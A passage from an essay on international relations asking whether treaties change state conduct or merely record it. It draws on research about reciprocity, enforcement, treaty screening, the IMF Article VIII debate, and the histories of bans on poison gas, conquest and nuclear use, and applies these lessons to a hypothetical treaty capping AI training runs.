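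Reciprocity may also work less well for AI because retaliation could take longer. Morrow estimated that once one army had broken a rule, there was a chance of over 40 per cent that the other would respond in kind the next day. A state that discovered a secret training run might need months to train a comparable model. In his theory, restraint is also hardest to maintain when one side is close to winning, because the winner need not fear retaliation afterwards. A government that thought its laboratories were weeks away from a decisive lead would be in much the same position.

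The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, gives a more sceptical reading, in which governments follow the laws of war when they would lose more from retaliation than they would gain by cheating. This is compatible with Morrow's results, and the two differ mainly in emphasis, since Morrow also thinks that a shared understanding fails unless keeping to it is in each side's interest. Posner adds that unclear rules can cause cooperation to break down, but that precise rules are difficult to write in advance.

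Chilton, in *Gaming the Laws of War*, considers Germany's treatment of its prisoners in the Second World War the clearest illustration of Morrow's argument. About 4 per cent of the prisoners from Western powers died, compared with 57 per cent of those from the Soviet Union, which had not ratified the relevant treaties. But Nazi racial policy is an obvious rival explanation, so this case is weak evidence for the argument. Morrow considers cultural explanations for the treatment of prisoners and rejects them in favour of reciprocity.

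Chilton also argues that if ratification matters because it reveals what a state is willing to do, campaigners who pressure reluctant governments into ratifying make it less informative. The information also becomes outdated, and ratification reveals little once nearly every state has joined, as with the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The parties to a small AI treaty among willing states might therefore learn more about one another than they would from a universal one, though the treaty would leave out the states that worry them most.

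### Matching the treaty to the problem

If some AI problems need only a common rule and others need inspectors and penalties, a single treaty covering them all may fit none well. Dalton (2026), in *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, argues for treating them separately. The essay draws on rational institutional design, a theory in which states shape agreements to suit the problem they face. Dalton would first ask which problems the international system could or should solve, and then work on narrower regimes for each. The main example is armed conflict, particularly autonomous weapons. Focusing on specific problems may leave governments with less to bargain over, and so make agreement more likely in the near term. Chang, in *Taming the Terminator*, similarly expects comprehensive rules on AI weapons to face geopolitical obstacles and recommends targeted measures.

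Morrow's data give this approach some support. He found little sign that armies responded to a violation on one issue by committing violations on another, so some rules survived while others were failing. He considers this evidence weak, but it suggests that a shared format for reporting incidents could survive a dispute over a training cap, at least if the format and the cap were in separate agreements.

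States may still be strongly tempted to break a narrow treaty. An army whose drones wait for human approval may lose to one whose drones do not, and limiting the negotiations to drones does not reduce that risk. Separate treaties also make it harder to trade one concession for another. Belmore might reject a training cap on its own but accept it as part of a package that gave it access to Arden's chips.

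## Whether treaties change conduct or record it: the statistical evidence

States keep most of the treaties they join, even though other states rarely punish them for a breach. In the early 1990s, the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes found this encouraging. If they were right, inspectors and penalties matter less than the hold-or-race game implies, and Arden and Belmore could sign an AI treaty and settle most of their difficulties by talking. But Downs and colleagues argue that states mostly sign undemanding treaties. If so, this record is a poor guide to whether states would comply with a strict training cap.

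### Easy treaties and demanding ones

Chayes and Chayes thought that states seldom break a treaty on purpose. Downs and colleagues call this the "managerial" school and say its members instead blame vague wording, governments' lack of means to comply, and social or economic changes that nobody can control. The school therefore recommends that parties talk disputes through, give weaker states money and technical help, and make one another's conduct easier to see. Chayes and Chayes saw little value in sanctions, which only major powers can impose alone and which may start a cycle of retaliation. They expected openness to deter even states that would cheat deliberately, because cheating gains them less if discovery is likely.

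Downs and colleagues answered that governments choose their treaties, so a low rate of violations may mean only that they avoid the difficult ones. They compared this to school orchestras choosing their music. A school board member who supports cuts to music budgets attends concerts in two districts and counts the mistakes. Orchestras in her own district rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to but make about as few mistakes as those in the other, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

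A treaty's depth is the equivalent of musical difficulty. For a pollution treaty, depth is the gap between the emissions it allows and the emissions there would have been without it. Nobody can observe the second figure, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions at signing or from the trend in earlier years. They admit that both methods are crude.

The choice between these methods would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose the largest training run in Arden uses 10 units of computation, the largest runs triple in size every year, and a treaty caps them at 30. The cap requires no change from present runs, and it still requires none from the trend after one year, but after three years it limits Arden to a ninth of the 270 units it would otherwise have used. Perfect compliance in the first year would therefore be very weak evidence that Arden would comply in the third.

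Their claim that deeper treaties need more enforcement rests on a model of two states that each set a tariff. Without a treaty, both set tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more if only the other did. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The states punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for a while. In one version of the model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs only two periods of punishment to hold. Even the threat of permanent punishment could sustain a cut of no more than about 37 per cent.

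The hold-or-race game works in a similar way. When racing alone was worth 5, an even chance of detection and a loss of 4 brought Arden's threshold for holding back to two-thirds. Suppose a stricter cap makes racing alone worth 7, because a rival that keeps to the cap falls further behind. If nothing else changes, the loss has to double to 8 to keep the threshold at two-thirds.

The American-Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s fit this account fairly well. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it was already building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, since most of the cuts in emissions came before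 ratification.

Later arms treaties were deeper. One eliminated the two countries' intermediate-range missiles, and the START treaty cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent. Neither had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these as deep cooperation, because they would have to be judged against the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer exists. This objection is not very convincing, since the treaty on intermediate-range missiles dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. And if critics can attribute every demanding treaty without penalties to a change in what governments wanted, it is hard to see what example could count against their theory.

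Trade better supports the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced this system in 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. The negotiations that created the WTO also lowered many trade barriers, and Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted such demanding terms without the tougher enforcement. European governments likewise strengthened the European Court of Justice as they took on deeper commitments.

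The managerial school also struggles to explain some violations of the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, since the American and Japanese navies could both weigh their ships. The treaty allowed the United States to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two of its carriers came to nearly 36,000. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

In one of the managerial school's favourite successes, greater openness and the threat of punishment probably both mattered. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged oil at sea at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. States then began to require separate ballast tanks, which made discharges unnecessary, and almost all owners installed them despite the cost. The new rule was easier to check, since an inspector can see a tank in port but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Ports could also detain a ship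 without the right certificate, which cost its operator about 20,000 dollars a day.

Downs and colleagues concede that new ideas, technology and price changes have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but object that nobody knows how to produce such changes on demand. They also suggest that deep treaties may work best among a few states that will rarely need to break them, though they say they do not know whether governments must choose between deep treaties and broad membership.

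### A treaty that changes nothing

Screening affects who joins a treaty, so it can make the treaty look successful even if the treaty has no effect.

Imagine 100 states and a new treaty. Before it opens for signature, 40 states already act as it requires 90 per cent of the time, and the other 60 do so 30 per cent of the time. All 40 of the good performers join, along with 10 of the others, and nobody's behaviour changes. The average compliance of the 50 parties is

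(40 × 90 + 10 × 30) / 50 = 78 per cent,

while the 50 non-parties average 30 per cent. An official who compared the two groups would credit the treaty with an improvement of 48 percentage points.

She would discover her mistake by comparing each group with its own earlier record. Before the treaty, the states that joined already averaged 78 per cent, and the states that stayed out already averaged 30. Researchers usually subtract the change among non-parties from the change among parties, which removes any trend that affects both groups equally. Here both changes are zero, so the method correctly estimates that the treaty had no effect.

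Even this comparison can mislead. Suppose voters in the 10 weaker states that join have just elected reformers, who raise compliance to 90 per cent for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The parties' average rises from 78 to 90 while the non-parties stay at 30, and the official wrongly attributes the 12-point gain to the treaty instead of the elections. To avoid this error, the official would need to compare these states with others that elected similar reformers but did not join. But if the reformers acted because they wanted to qualify for the treaty, then the treaty did cause the gain. And if they acted several years before their states joined, a comparison that starts on the day of joining would miss it.

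### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

All these difficulties appear in a long debate about the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under Article VIII of the fund's founding treaty, a government promises not to restrict "current" payments, so that people can obtain foreign currency to pay for imports or interest on foreign debt. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to break this promise. Each member chooses when to accept Article VIII, cannot withdraw its acceptance, and gets no direct reward for it. According to *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000), a new member had only about an even chance of accepting within 31 years.

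Simmons argued that acceptance puts a government's reputation with investors and traders at stake, so breaking the rule does the government more harm than it would have before. She also found a strong regional pattern in which a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a region's members that had accepted Article VIII raised the rate at which the others accepted by about 31 per cent. Governments that had accepted were also less likely to impose restrictions if their neighbours were keeping to the rule. A regional norm could explain this pattern, although Simmons's own explanation is that neighbours compete for the same business. Pressure from the IMF seemed to matter less, since countries that borrowed from the fund were slower to accept.

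The data run from 1967 to 1997 and cover up to 133 members. Members that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for members that had not. This 50-point gap is close to the one in the imaginary example. After allowing for economic conditions and other measurable differences, Simmons still estimated that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

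Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at how states behaved before they accepted the IMF's Article VIII. The share that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before acceptance. Once she allowed for measurable differences between states, those about to accept behaved just like those that already had. Restrictions were rarest in the year of acceptance and became somewhat more common again about two years later. The IMF was a major cause of this pattern because it usually persuaded a country to lift its restrictions before urging it to accept Article VIII.

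Her statistical model has one equation for whether a state accepts Article VIII and two for whether it restricts payments, one for states that have accepted and one for states that have not. Let *μ* be the unmeasured factors that make a state more likely to accept, and *ε* the unmeasured factors that make it more likely to restrict payments. If *μ* and *ε* are uncorrelated, comparing states while controlling for their measured differences gives the right estimate of the treaty's effect. But a government that believes in open markets is probably both more likely to accept and less likely to restrict. In that case *μ* and *ε* are negatively correlated, and the usual estimates of the treaty's effect include the effect of that belief.

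Von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53 for states that had accepted. With her correction, acceptance made restrictions about 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a state lifted them. By the second year the effect had almost disappeared. She concluded that the treaty mostly screened its parties and had little power to constrain them if their circumstances changed.

In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments, because one that sincerely intends to comply may later be tempted not to, and its promise may then hold it back. They also argued that a government might lift restrictions before accepting a treaty because it was preparing to make a promise it could keep. If so, the treaty caused part of the improvement that came before acceptance.

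Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical flaw. Von Stein's equation for who accepts included a marker for the years after acceptance, which only states that have accepted can have. The model therefore predicted 1,232 observations with near certainty, which makes its estimates unreliable. Simmons and Hopkins then changed one feature at a time and found that most of the gap between the two results came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions. In one comparison, switching off the correction for hidden factors raised von Stein's estimate only from 13 to 16 points.

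They used matching for their own analysis, dividing the data into six-year periods and finding 66 in which a country accepted Article VIII in the fifth year. They then searched 1,634 periods without an acceptance for close matches, in which the country had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar economy. Von Stein had treated political will as unmeasurable, but they looked for signs of it in a country's openness to foreign capital, its membership of the world trade regime and its level of democracy. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 cases, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

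| Work | Method | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Controls for measured differences | Up to 27 percentage points |
| Von Stein | Model that also allows for hidden differences | 13 points in the first year after restrictions end, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching with similar countries | 18 points in the year of acceptance (95 per cent interval −1 to 36) and 24 points a year later (4 to 43) |

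Matching does not settle the question, because it assumes that the matched countries have no important hidden differences, which von Stein doubted. The intervals are also wide. In one of the data sets, about two-thirds of the matched countries were still restricting payments the year before they accepted, so the result applies mainly to states that promised first and reformed afterwards. It is weaker evidence about the many that had already reformed.

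A change of government offers a different test, because the new government inherits a promise it did not choose to make. Article VIII seems to constrain governments less once a party with different economic views takes office, but it still has some effect. The treaty probably both attracted reformers and helped hold them to their reforms, though nobody can say with much confidence how large each effect was.

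Even a treaty that only screens can change what states expect of one another. In the example of the 100 states, average compliance is 54 per cent, so an observer who knew nothing else about a state would put its chance of complying at 0.54. If she learned that the state was a party, she would raise this to 0.78. Arden, whose threshold is two-thirds, would therefore race against a state chosen at random but hold back against a party. The treaty would have changed Arden's conduct by revealing information about other states.

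But if all 60 weak performers also joined, the average for parties would fall back to 54 per cent and membership would no longer be a sign of strong performance. Von Stein thinks Article VIII worked as a signal because governments first had to make the effort to lift their restrictions. An AI treaty could likewise make domestic laws and inspections a condition of joining.

### Human rights treaties

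Human rights treaties should be among the least likely to change conduct, because a government that tortures its own citizens does no direct harm to the other parties and gives them little reason to retaliate. A government that restricts payments, by contrast, may lose foreign business.

In an early study, published in 2002, the American legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared states that had ratified human rights treaties with states that had not, and found that those that ratified often had no better records and sometimes had worse ones. Simmons's 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* challenged this view by examining how treaties affect politics within countries. Ratification can force a government to take up an issue it would have ignored, give lawyers something to cite in court, and give campaigners a promise to hold the government to. Simmons found that treaties helped most in countries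 that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in a stable democracy usually have good protection already, while people under a secure dictator have no independent court to turn to and risk prison if they organise.

The measurements may also have been misleading. Researchers mostly score countries from annual reports by organisations such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that the writers of these reports have gradually looked harder for abuses and applied stricter standards. If a country's police torture 100 people in each of two years, but monitors learn of 40 cases in the first year and 80 in the second, the country's record appears twice as bad although its conduct is the same. Because governments were also ratifying more treaties over these decades, ratification could look useless or even harmful.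 Fariss built an index that allows for the changing standard. It shows respect for human rights improving over time, and states that have ratified the Convention against Torture score better on it than those that have not.

That does not prove the treaty caused the improvement. Chilton and Posner, who plotted ratifications of the torture convention against Fariss's index from 1950 to 2010, warn that features of the data may lead researchers to see a positive effect where none exists. If conduct improves and ratifications rise over the same decades, almost any simple comparison will link them. Fariss's correction removes a bias against treaties, but also makes it easier to mistake a worldwide trend for the effect of a treaty.

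### A review of 224 studies

Any single treaty may be unusual, so Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on many in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects numerically. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*. The team took 199 estimates from these studies, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

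Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but the team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some treaties may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty and was associated with more child labour, while the GATT, a trade agreement, had one of the largest effects in reducing it. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic rewards. This explanation is doubtful, because governments that ratified four prominent human rights treaties received hardly any additional aid, trade agreements or praise. Changes in measurement standards might explain some of the apparent harm.

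The team also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions, and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. This favours Downs over Chayes and Chayes, who had expected much from transparency. The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed enforcement among the planned comparisons, so the finding is less likely to be a chance result of making many comparisons. But governments may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply, so the screening problem also applies to treaty design.

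There was also some sign that treaties work better when fewer states negotiate them. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators at large conferences weaken the text to satisfy everyone. A training cap agreed by a few leading AI states might avoid this.

The timing of the effects bears most directly on whether treaties create norms. Studies that looked for a change when states signed found larger effects than those that looked later. Hoffman writes that the effects were much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force. The team concluded that treaties work more through socialisation, in which officials come to adopt a standard by dealing with one another, than through later legal processes.

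If this is right, states can begin to form a norm while they negotiate, and an AI treaty could have some influence even if it never entered into force. Diplomats would also be wrong to treat the talks as only a preliminary to the agreement. The finding would fit the mixed position, but most of the effect would come from the negotiations rather than the binding text.

The IMF case suggests another explanation, that reforms lead states to sign. Conduct was best in the year of acceptance because governments had reformed beforehand, often at the IMF's urging. If a study dates the effect from signature, researchers could mistake the reforms that led a state to sign for socialisation. They could distinguish these explanations by examining states that joined the negotiations but never signed. If the talks themselves change officials' minds, conduct in these states should improve too.

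It is also hard to see how enforcement could matter so much if treaties have lost their effect by the time they enter into force, since no state can impose a treaty's sanctions before then. Perhaps governments take negotiations more seriously when they know that sanctions will follow, or perhaps the two results come from different sets of treaties.

The review is also limited because researchers have measured the effects of only a few of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, often those with convenient data. It included only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the bilateral American-Soviet agreements that a deal between Washington and Beijing would most resemble. Few security treaties had usable studies, so the failure to find a significant effect among them is weak evidence that security treaties do not work.

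The outcomes also range from trade flows to child labour, which have no common unit. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, normally the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). An improvement of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 gives a Z of 4, while one of 10 points with a standard error of 5 gives a Z of only 2. A small effect measured precisely may therefore look stronger than a large one measured imprecisely. This may favour trade treaties, since governments have counted imports for centuries, and it would disadvantage any treaty meant to prevent rare disasters.

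### What a compliance rate leaves out

Hoffman and colleagues mostly looked at outcomes. Much of the earlier debate was about compliance, which is hard to measure. Simmons points out that nobody knows what denominator to use for a compliance rate. To calculate how often states obey a ban on invasion, a researcher would need to count the times a state could have invaded but did not, and there is no obvious way to do this. It is also hard to judge whether a government has complied when it acts in deliberately ambiguous ways, or tries to comply and falls short.

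A compliance rate can also rank treaties in the wrong order. Suppose one treaty requires every state to cut a pollutant by 2 per cent, and all do. Another requires a cut of 40 per cent, and every state manages 25. The first treaty has a compliance rate of 100 per cent and the second zero, yet the second has removed more than twelve times as much pollution, assuming no state would have made cuts without it. Similarly, a strict AI treaty that laboratories sometimes broke could restrain them more than a loose one they always kept.

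Comparing parties with non-parties can also miss a norm that a treaty created. Simmons (2010) notes in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* that states may adopt a treaty's standards without ratifying it. In the example of 100 states, if the treaty makes its standard so widely accepted that every state's compliance rises by 5 percentage points, the parties now average 83 per cent and the non-parties 35. The gap is still 48 points, and subtracting one group's improvement from the other's gives 5 − 5 = 0. This calculation correctly showed that the useless treaty had no effect, but it would also show no effect here, where the treaty changed every state's behaviour.

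Trade agreements also seem to affect countries outside them. Membership of the WTO and its predecessor appears to increase trade between members by about 23 per cent on average, and trade between members and non-members by about 14 per cent. Measuring only the difference between these figures would miss most of the effect. The spread of norms beyond a treaty's parties should be even harder to detect, because customs records don't capture it.

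Statistical studies of conduct also cannot show directly whether a treaty has changed what people expect. Survey experiments come closer. The political scientist Michael Tomz asked people about a government policy and told some of them that it would violate international law. Simmons reports that those who were told this were much more likely to oppose the policy, and that there was also evidence that legal agreements raised expectations of compliance. She warns that survey attitudes do not easily turn into electoral pressure. For a training cap, the opinions that matter most might be those of the few officials and engineers who know about a forbidden run, and a public survey reveals little about them.

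## Bans written before the practice existed: gas, conquest, nuclear weapons and landmines

In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague banned shells filled with poison gas, although no army yet had any. Almost every state has since joined a treaty that outlaws chemical weapons. If the early ban led to the later restraint, then a treaty can create a norm before any practice exists. Statistical studies are a poor way to test this because they tend to miss norms that spread beyond a treaty's parties. The histories of a few famous bans are more useful because they at least show whether the text or the restraint came first.

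### Gas

The Hague Declaration banned projectiles designed to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (quoted in NDU Press, 2020). It applied only in wars between its parties, and stopped applying if a non-party joined the fighting. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, report that the delegates accepted it largely because they did not think it very important. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, refused to support it. He argued that nobody had properly tested such shells, so the conference would be voting without knowing the facts.

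The delegates of 1899 were extending an old rule to a new technology, which is probably easier than inventing a rule. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* traces a custom against poison in war back to a Franco-German treaty of 1675. More than a dozen European states signed a declaration against poison and poison gas in 1874 but did not ratify it.

The declaration failed its first test. In April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Cylinders are not projectiles, so German officials could claim they had obeyed the letter of the ban. They also disputed the reasoning behind it, arguing that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. Other armies soon followed, and by the end of the war all the main ones were using gas.

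Richard Price, a political scientist who studies the taboo on chemical weapons, thinks the Hague Declaration mattered even though it failed. When governments discussed gas again at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised them to treat it like any other weapon. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban instead. The other delegates agreed, partly because they believed they were only restating earlier treaties. The Washington treaty never entered into force, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to either ban without the Hague Declaration.

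Luck also helped. After the First World War, American and British chemical companies wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' chemical warfare departments wanted to survive. Both exaggerated the horrors of future gas attacks to win support. The campaign backfired because the public concluded that governments should ban gas.

Many states joined the Geneva Protocol on condition that they could retaliate with gas, so in effect they promised only not to use it first. The United States signed but did not ratify until 1975. Japan, which had also not ratified, used gas in China. But neither side made significant use of it on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, and the early bans might explain that restraint.

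There are other explanations for why Germany did not use gas in battle, and none of them requires a norm. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that Germany's newest chemical agents were not ready when the war began. German commanders then lost interest in gas because they were winning without it and were short of raw materials. The armed forces also feared Allied retaliation.

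Price and Tannenwald accept that these factors played a part but think they leave too much unexplained. American troops did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and Japan could hardly have retaliated with gas. Armies were also unprepared for gas warfare partly because legal and moral opposition had kept them from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon. And if fear of retaliation was enough to prevent the use of gas, it is odd that it did not also prevent the firebombing of cities.

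The Pacific example is less clear than it looks, because American use of gas against Japan might have encouraged Germany to use it in Europe. The argument about unpreparedness seems stronger to me than either of the others would be alone, but

 it is hard to test, since nobody can observe how armies would have prepared if governments had never banned gas.

*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91 per cent supported using chemical weapons against Japan, but 67 per cent wanted them only for retaliation and only 24 per cent wanted to use them first. Most of the soldiers therefore favoured the same limit as the Geneva Protocol, although their country had not ratified it. They may have respected the rule or simply not wanted to face gas themselves.

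Statistical studies have not settled whether a norm or deterrence better explains the decline of chemical warfare. Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar compared the two explanations across wars between states and concluded that a norm explains it better. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* replied that they had presented some data inaccurately and had not dealt properly with the alternatives.

How governments talk about violations is better evidence that expectations changed. In the 1920s, the American senator David Reed could still oppose the Geneva Protocol by arguing that gas was more humane than bayonets and shrapnel. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, but neither government defended it as humane. Iraq did not admit to using it until the last year of the war, when it pleaded self-defence and claimed to support the general rule.

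The norm against gas did not protect everyone equally. Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told his critics that they lived on "a civilized continent" and that views on gas differed. War on the Rocks argues that other governments still react more weakly when the victims are not Western.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, went much further than the Geneva Protocol by banning production and possession and setting up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It also closed the kind of gap that Germany had used in 1915 by banning toxic chemicals according to the purpose for which somebody makes or keeps them, rather than listing gases or devices. According to The Trench, experts at the League of Nations worked out this better definition in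 the years after the Geneva Protocol had established the ban.

In July 2023, OPCW (2023) confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, in Kentucky. Its inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. The convention had 193 members at the time. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* lists the four states outside it as Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. It also reports that the OPCW and many governments have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks and using them.

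Gas is therefore a fairly good example of a ban that came before the norm. Governments could agree in 1899 because no army depended on gas shells. They might also find it easier to outlaw a use of AI that nobody relies on yet than to cap training runs that companies have already planned and financed. But the first gas ban collapsed within sixteen years, and restoring the norm took another treaty, a good deal of luck and many years. If a cap on AI training failed in its first crisis, governments might not get a second chance.

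### The 1928 pact and conquest

In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Eleven years later, several of them began the Second World War. The pact became a standard example of a useless treaty, but the American law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that it changed the world. Before the pact, a state could lawfully keep territory it had conquered, but afterwards other states increasingly treated conquest as illegal.

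Hathaway and Shapiro collected more than 800 transfers of territory between 1816 and 2014 and identified those that involved force. They summarise the results in their reply to critics in Jackson, Gorman and colleagues' *Roundtable XXI-15* (2019).

| | 1816–1928 | After the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests per year | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Territory conquered per year | 295,486 km² | 14,950 km² |
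| Average size of a conquest (second row divided by first) | about 244,000 km² | about 57,500 km² |

Conquests became about 79 per cent rarer, and the area that changed hands each year fell by 95 per cent. Hathaway and Shapiro also calculate that an average state once faced a conquest about once in a human lifetime and now faces one once or twice in a thousand years. Part of that last change is due to there being many more states now, which lowers the average risk to each for any given number of conquests.

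Their explanation of how the pact worked begins with Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. The US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise gains made in violation of the pact, and the League of Nations soon adopted the same policy. Without recognition, a conqueror may struggle to sell the territory's resources or even get mail delivered there, so conquest becomes less profitable. In 1941, the US attorney general also relied on the pact to justify helping Britain while the United States was still neutral. After the war, the victors reversed nearly all the conquests made since 1928.

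The timing does not fit this account well. Conquest declined only slightly between 1929 and 1948. Figures from the political scientist Mark Zacher, which Goettlich (2025) reproduces in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, also show the main decline coming later. Territory changed hands in 20 of 25 territorial conflicts (80 per cent) from 1815 to 1917, 16 of 18 (89 per cent) from 1918 to 1945, the period that included the pact, and 12 of 40 (30 per cent) from 1946 to 2000. The Second World War, nuclear weapons and American power could all help explain a change after 1945.

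John Mueller, one of the critics in the roundtable, thinks the First World War had already convinced people in developed countries that war was unacceptable. He believes the pact only codified this norm and that history would have been much the same without it. Another critic, Stephen Wertheim, considers the founding of the League a larger change and points out that the pact banned aggressive war in general, not just conquest. He argues that Hathaway and Shapiro make a largely failed treaty look successful by counting only conquests. Daniel Gorman finds their case more convincing but doubts that the pact could have worked without the Second World War.

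Hathaway and Shapiro agree with Gorman that the pact was only the beginning. They also say they need not show that nothing else could have had the same result. If two fires burn down a house, each is a cause, even though either alone would have destroyed it. But they think Stimson would probably have recognised Japan's conquest without the pact.

This is plausible but not certain. The United States had never joined the League, so Stimson could not rely on the League's own ban on aggression. He could have relied on a 1922 treaty in which Japan and other powers promised to respect China's territory. The pact, however, gave officials a public reason for refusing recognition anywhere in the world.

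Goettlich objects that conquest was not freely permitted before 1928. Between 1815 and 1914, European states took no territory from one another's established colonies, even while they violently conquered other peoples. He attributes this restraint largely to European international law and to a shared idea of "civilisation" that excluded the peoples being conquered. If he is right, the twentieth-century rule widened an older one that had protected only states considered civilised.

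It is also unclear how far conquest has declined. The dataset may leave out failed attempts, as a post on the blog Duck of Minerva notes, so a fall in successful conquests might partly mean that defenders have become better at resisting. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that attempts to take part of a state remained much more common than earlier studies had suggested. Governments now tend to seize small, thinly populated and undefended areas, and Altman infers that they mainly want to avoid the risk of war and do not necessarily object to taking land. The fall in the average size of a conquest also fits his account.

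Even so, other states' reactions have changed. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Hathaway and Shapiro note, Western governments called the annexation illegal, not merely foolish or unprofitable, and imposed sanctions. O'Mahoney likewise observes in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (2024) that states now often refuse to recognise what others gain by force. There is thus better evidence that the pact helped change what states expect of one another than that it reduced conquest. That change may still matter to a victim, since a government whose ownership nobody has recognised can be made to give the land back, as happened after 1945.

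### Nuclear weapons: restraint without a ban

The practice of not using nuclear weapons began before any treaty banned their use. No such treaty existed when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and most Americans supported the attacks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, wanted to drop as many bombs on Japan as were ready. Yet no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

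Fear of retaliation explains much of this, but it does not explain why the United States held back during its first decade as a nuclear power, when it had almost no reason to fear a nuclear reply. Nina Tannenwald attributes part of that restraint to a taboo that developed gradually. President Truman, who had ordered the attacks on Japan, was horrified at the thought of ordering another and put the weapons under civilian control. His successor, Eisenhower, tried to make small nuclear weapons as usable as any others. When he and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles considered using such weapons in Korea in 1953, they seem to have worried more about hostile public opinion than about any military danger.

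The restraint later came to seem natural. During a 1958 crisis over islands off the Chinese coast, State Department officials who thought Dulles too eager to use nuclear weapons showed him how many civilians a nuclear attack would kill, which may have made him less eager. By the 1991 Gulf War, a senior American official could reportedly dismiss the nuclear option by saying, "We just don't do things like that."

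Price and Tannenwald conclude that the nuclear taboo is probably stronger than the one on gas, although it developed without a legal ban. Later arms control agreements built on the taboo and made it more stable. A treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. So an international norm can form and last for decades before any treaty supports it.

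Waiting for a norm to form may still be unsafe. Price and Tannenwald stress how much the norm's development depended on chance, including an early shortage of bombs, and suggest that history might have gone very differently if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. Advocates of an early AI treaty can fairly point out that the nuclear norm began only after two cities had been destroyed, and that nobody knew at the time whether it would hold.

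Other scholars doubt that there is a taboo at all. In a survey experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. They gave different groups different odds of success for each strike. Only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Many of those who opposed the nuclear strike worried mainly that it would set a precedent for nuclear attacks on the United States or its allies.

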